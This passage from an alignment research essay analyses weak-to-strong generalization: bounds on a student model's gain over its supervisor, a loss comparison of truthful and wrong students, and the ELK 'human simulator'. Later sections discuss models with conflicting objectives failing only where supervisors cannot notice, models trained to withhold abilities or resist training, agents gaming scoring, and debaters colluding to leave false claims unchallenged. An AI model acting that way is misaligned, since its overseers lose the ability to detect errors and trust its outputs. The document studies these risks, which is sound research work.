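Goel and colleagues separated the student's own knowledge from what it learned from its supervisor, averaging results over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students answered 71.9% of questions correctly where the ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong, and still answered 42.2% correctly where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the first result to the student's own knowledge and the second to the supervisor. The 71.9% is a useful reference point for experiments with conflicting objectives, because even these cooperative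 students failed on more than a quarter of the questions that only the ceiling model got right.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical version of the same idea. In their model, each task has an easy component specific to that task and a hard component shared by many tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy component, but a pretrained student can learn that component from the supervisor's labels while keeping the hard one from pretraining.

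They also study a simpler case, in which both models fit linear functions with a penalty on large weights. With the standard penalty, the student can outperform its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small. If the student's penalty suits the task better, it can outperform even a supervisor whose penalty has the best possible strength. Pretraining is one way a student might acquire such an advantage.

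The results from cooperative students depend on the student knowing the intended task and on nothing more prominent competing with it. The student probably keeps that knowledge under most conflicts, since Mallen and colleagues could often recover correct answers from the activations of models trained to give wrong ones. But it may still respond according to its second objective, and weak labels might make that objective more prominent instead of the intended task. Reading the activations helps only if someone can train a classifier to do it, and Burns and colleagues trained theirs on true labels.

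### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

A cooperative student that disagrees with its supervisor has presumably rejected some of the supervisor's errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Let $f^*$ be the true task, $f_w$ the supervisor and $f_s$ the student, and let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two models' predictions. Then

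$$d(f_s, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w)$$

If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.20 and the student's disagreement with the supervisor is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the student's measured gain over the supervisor closely matched their disagreement.

The theorem requires the student to be the best fit to the weak labels among all the functions it could learn. Those functions must include the true task, and they must form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. The set is convex, for example, if training changes only a model's last linear layer. The proof uses a triangle with the supervisor, the student and the true task at its corners. Since the student is the closest point to the supervisor in a convex set that contains the true task, the angle at the student is at least 90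 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the true task is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

A student with a second objective is no longer the best fit to the weak labels. In an invented example of what can go wrong, the truth is at (0, 0) and the supervisor is at (1, 2), so the supervisor's squared error is 5. The student can reach only points on the horizontal axis, and a conflicting objective gives it a second target with the same weight as the supervisor.

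| Student | Where it ends up | Squared disagreement with the supervisor | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Second target at (5, 0) | (3, 0) | 8 | 9 |
| Second target at (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | 8 | 1 |

The two students with conflicting objectives disagree with the supervisor equally, but one is much worse than the supervisor and the other much better. The theorem still applies to the worse student if we compare it with a blend of its two targets, the midpoint (3, 1). That blend has a squared error of 10, and the student improves on it by exactly the disagreement between the student and the blend, which is 1. So the theorem guarantees improvement only over the blend, which may be far less accurate than the supervisor.

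Later theory by Xu and colleagues requires neither a convex set nor one that contains the true task, but it adds a correction term that can cancel the gain. This term is the student's typical error multiplied by the student's typical distance from an average teacher, whose predictions are the average over all the supervisors that could have led to this student. A second objective can pull the student away from this average, so the correction may grow and leave no guaranteed gain.

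Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bound the student's error on both sides. With $D$ as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $C$ as a constant, their result is

$$\left|D(f^*, f_s) - D(f^*, f_w)\right| \le C\sqrt{D(f_w, f_s)}$$

The amount of disagreement between the student and its supervisor limits how far they can differ in quality, but doesn't determine which of them is better. This limit should still hold when the student has conflicting objectives, because it doesn't depend on why their predictions differ. It also makes weak-to-strong training awkward, because a large gain requires a large disagreement, which training on weak labels reduces.

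If a cooperative student can't represent the whole task, its disagreement with the supervisor can fail to show which of them is more accurate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an example with three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1. The supervisor predicts $2u + z + v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$, and its average squared disagreement with the supervisor is 1. If the truth is $u/2 + v$, the supervisor's average squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the truth is $-u/2 - v$, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25. The student is therefore worse than its supervisor in the first case and better in the second, but no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two. A developer would need some true labels, or extra information about how the supervisor learned.

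### Two students with the same record

The effect of a conflict is easiest to see by comparing two possible students. They give the same answers wherever the supervisor is reliable. In the blind spot, one gives the true answer and the other the wrong answer, each with confidence $p$. Let $q$ be the share of weak labels in the blind spot that are right. If the labels are simple verdicts, the average losses there are

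$$L_{\text{truthful}} = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

$$L_{\text{wrong}} = -q\log(1-p) - (1-q)\log p$$

Subtracting the truthful student's loss from the wrong student's gives

$$L_{\text{wrong}} - L_{\text{truthful}} = (2q-1)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the results are:

| Share of blind-spot labels that are right | Truthful student's loss | Wrong student's loss | Truthful student's advantage |
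|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.42 | 0.98 | −0.44 |

At 0.6, training favours the truthful student, and at 0.4 it just as strongly favours one that answers wrongly. At 0.5, the labels favour neither, so the outcome depends on the model's pretraining, any behaviour it has already learned, and any second objective.

We can make this more precise by imagining a learner that weighs the two students as hypotheses. After $n$ blind-spot labels, its odds are

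$$\log\frac{P(\text{truthful} \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{labels})} = \log\frac{P(\text{truthful})}{P(\text{wrong})} + n(2q-1)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Neural networks don't learn by doing this calculation, but it separates the model's starting preference from the evidence in the labels. With 400 labels and $q = 0.6$, the second term is about 176, which outweighs almost any starting preference. This suggests that a supervisor only slightly better than chance in its blind spot could be enough.

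A second objective raises the standard that the labels have to meet. Suppose it lowers the wrong student's loss by $c$ for each blind-spot example. The truthful student then has the lower total loss only if

$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, at least 57% of the blind-spot labels must be right.

The margin may be much smaller, because students can adjust their confidence. At $q = 0.6$, the truthful student does best with a confidence of 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.673. The other student can give the wrong answer with a confidence barely above 0.5 and have a loss of about 0.693. The truthful student's advantage then falls from 0.44 to 0.02, which even a weak second objective could outweigh.

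Labels can also be mostly wrong on some topics in the blind spot even when $q$ averages more than 0.5. If $q$ is 0.8 in one half of the blind spot and 0.4 in the other, it averages 0.6. With $p$ again at 0.9, a student that is truthful in the first half and wrong in the second has a lower loss than one that is truthful throughout. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan assume a similar condition to $q > 0.5$, that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong. But their classes can be as broad as "all positive texts", so the assumption can hold even when most labels in the blind spot are wrong.

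With soft labels, the formula still works, but $q$ becomes the supervisor's average confidence in the correct answer. A supervisor might be right on 60% of cases with a confidence of 0.6, and wrong on the rest with a confidence of 0.8 in the wrong answer. Its average confidence in the correct answer is then only 0.44, so its labels favour the wrong student even though it is usually right.

### The human simulator

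*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem before the first weak-to-strong experiments. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening. People train the reporter on situations they understand, hoping that it will also answer truthfully when a thief has tampered with the camera in a way they can't detect.

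Training could produce a "direct translator", a reporter that puts the system's own understanding into human terms, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. If the people who label the data never make mistakes, both reporters give the same answers in training and so have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one training will produce. If the labelers do make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

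In the two-student argument, $n$ is 0 when training uses only well-understood cases, so the labels contribute nothing, just as they do when half of them are wrong. Students trained on Yang and colleagues' filtered labels were in almost the same position.

The simulator also does better than either student in the table. If it predicts every weak label, right or wrong, with a confidence of 0.9, its loss is 0.11 for any $q$. At $q = 0.6$, the truthful student's loss is 0.88 higher per example. The truthful student can therefore have a lower loss than the consistently wrong student but a higher loss than one that can predict its supervisor's errors. Today's students seem to be poor at predicting these errors, which is one reason they outperform their supervisors.

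The simulator is hard to rule out with a test that doesn't require knowing the truth. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the system has information that a person can't get from watching the video. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary more but are no more truthful.

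Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that work even in the worst case, so they needed to show only that a simulator was possible, and they don't estimate how likely one is. Their simulator also has no aim of its own. A conflicting objective adds another way to be wrong, because the student might favour that objective where the labels are uninformative and imitate the supervisor where the labels are systematically wrong.

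### How the experiments differ from future systems

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the future case that could make their results too optimistic. One, which they call "imitation saliency", is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the judgements of small models, so copying was harder for them. When the researchers put the weak label in the prompt, PGR fell almost to zero, and the confidence loss raised it only to about 0.05 on average.

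They call the other difference "pretraining leakage". Text on the internet contains many human-level answers to questions like those in the experiments, so the student's ability may have been unusually easy to draw out. No such text exists for knowledge that people don't have. To test this, the researchers used DINO image models, which learn from pictures without any labels, as students of AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and another reached 64.2%, against 74.9%. The students therefore recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet and their ceilings (their PGRs), which shows that weak supervision can draw out knowledge that a student never saw expressed as labels. However, the test used object recognition, which people do well.

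In the two-student argument, both differences affect where the model starts. The simulator is readily available if the model is good at predicting people, and the truthful student may be less available if the relevant knowledge never appeared in the training text. Neither difference involves a conflicting objective, but the first could make such an objective more dangerous, because a model that predicts human mistakes accurately has the information it would need to fail only where people won't notice. It seemed implausible that the small students in Yang and colleagues' experiments had this information, but it is less implausible for a model trained on a large share of what people have written.

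### The case for optimism and the case for doubt

Burns and colleagues, the best-known optimists, call their results "highly encouraging" and argue that a strong model should already understand most of the tasks that matter for alignment, such as judging whether an instruction has been followed. Charikar and colleagues go further and imagine a superhuman model that learns from many people while discarding each person's errors. *Trust Functions* adds practical evidence for this optimism. Its students trained on carefully filtered weak labels performed nearly as well as students trained on true labels, and sometimes better.

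Yang and colleagues doubt that good average performance is strong evidence about cases the supervisor can't check. Other results suggest that the gains are fragile even for cooperative students. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that weak supervision becomes much less effective on unfamiliar data, and that some students ended up worse than their supervisors. Its proposed remedy is for the student to learn, during training, how much weight to give each of several supervisors. Like many other remedies, this relies on the student's judgement. Goel and colleagues worry that leading models' mistakes are becoming more similar, which would leave student and supervisor less able to correct each other.

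The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Burns and colleagues think that ordinary human supervision won't be enough for superhuman models, and they list the assumptions their plan depends on, including that concepts such as honesty will be natural to future models, in a form people would endorse if they understood what the model does. Christiano and colleagues saw many promising approaches that nobody had yet explored.

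Optimists and doubters disagree about how a model will behave where the labels provide little guidance. Optimists expect its pretrained understanding of the task to guide it there, and the results with cooperative students support them. Those results are much weaker evidence about a student with a conflicting objective, because that objective can guide its behavior instead. The doubters' case rests more on arguments than on measurements, but the arguments apply directly to such students.

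### Does the student start out honest?

Burns and colleagues assume in their alignment plan that pretrained models are not deceptively aligned. If they are right, a developer can apply weak supervision before the model forms goals of its own.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't settle whether current models have goals that their training signal doesn't reward. Researchers trained two models in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game to withhold abilities, and Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning. These experiments show that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. Apparent goals can also have simpler causes, as in the shutdown case that Gupta and colleagues describe. When Claude agents gamed the scoring in Wen and colleagues' experiment, they raised the number that measured their success, so their goal was rewarded, although the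 researchers didn't intend it. Stronger evidence would be behaviour that persists across many situations after researchers have removed the instructions and rewards that could explain it.

The same question applies to debate and to prover-verifier training, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker one can check. If a model is honest both before and after such training, the training may have rewarded honesty or merely left it unchanged. Suppose a judge sides with the truth in a fraction $q$ of debates and the winner gets a reward of 1. Arguing for the truth then earns $2q - 1$ more on average than arguing against it, so it has no advantage when $q$ is 0.5. Two debaters with the same conflicting objective might both leave a false claim unchallenged, which would keep $q$ low. Training would reward a debater for challenging the claim, but only if one of them tried. To test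 this, researchers could start with a model trained to hold back the decisive argument in the judge's blind spot, and see whether debate or prover-verifier training gets the model to make that argument.
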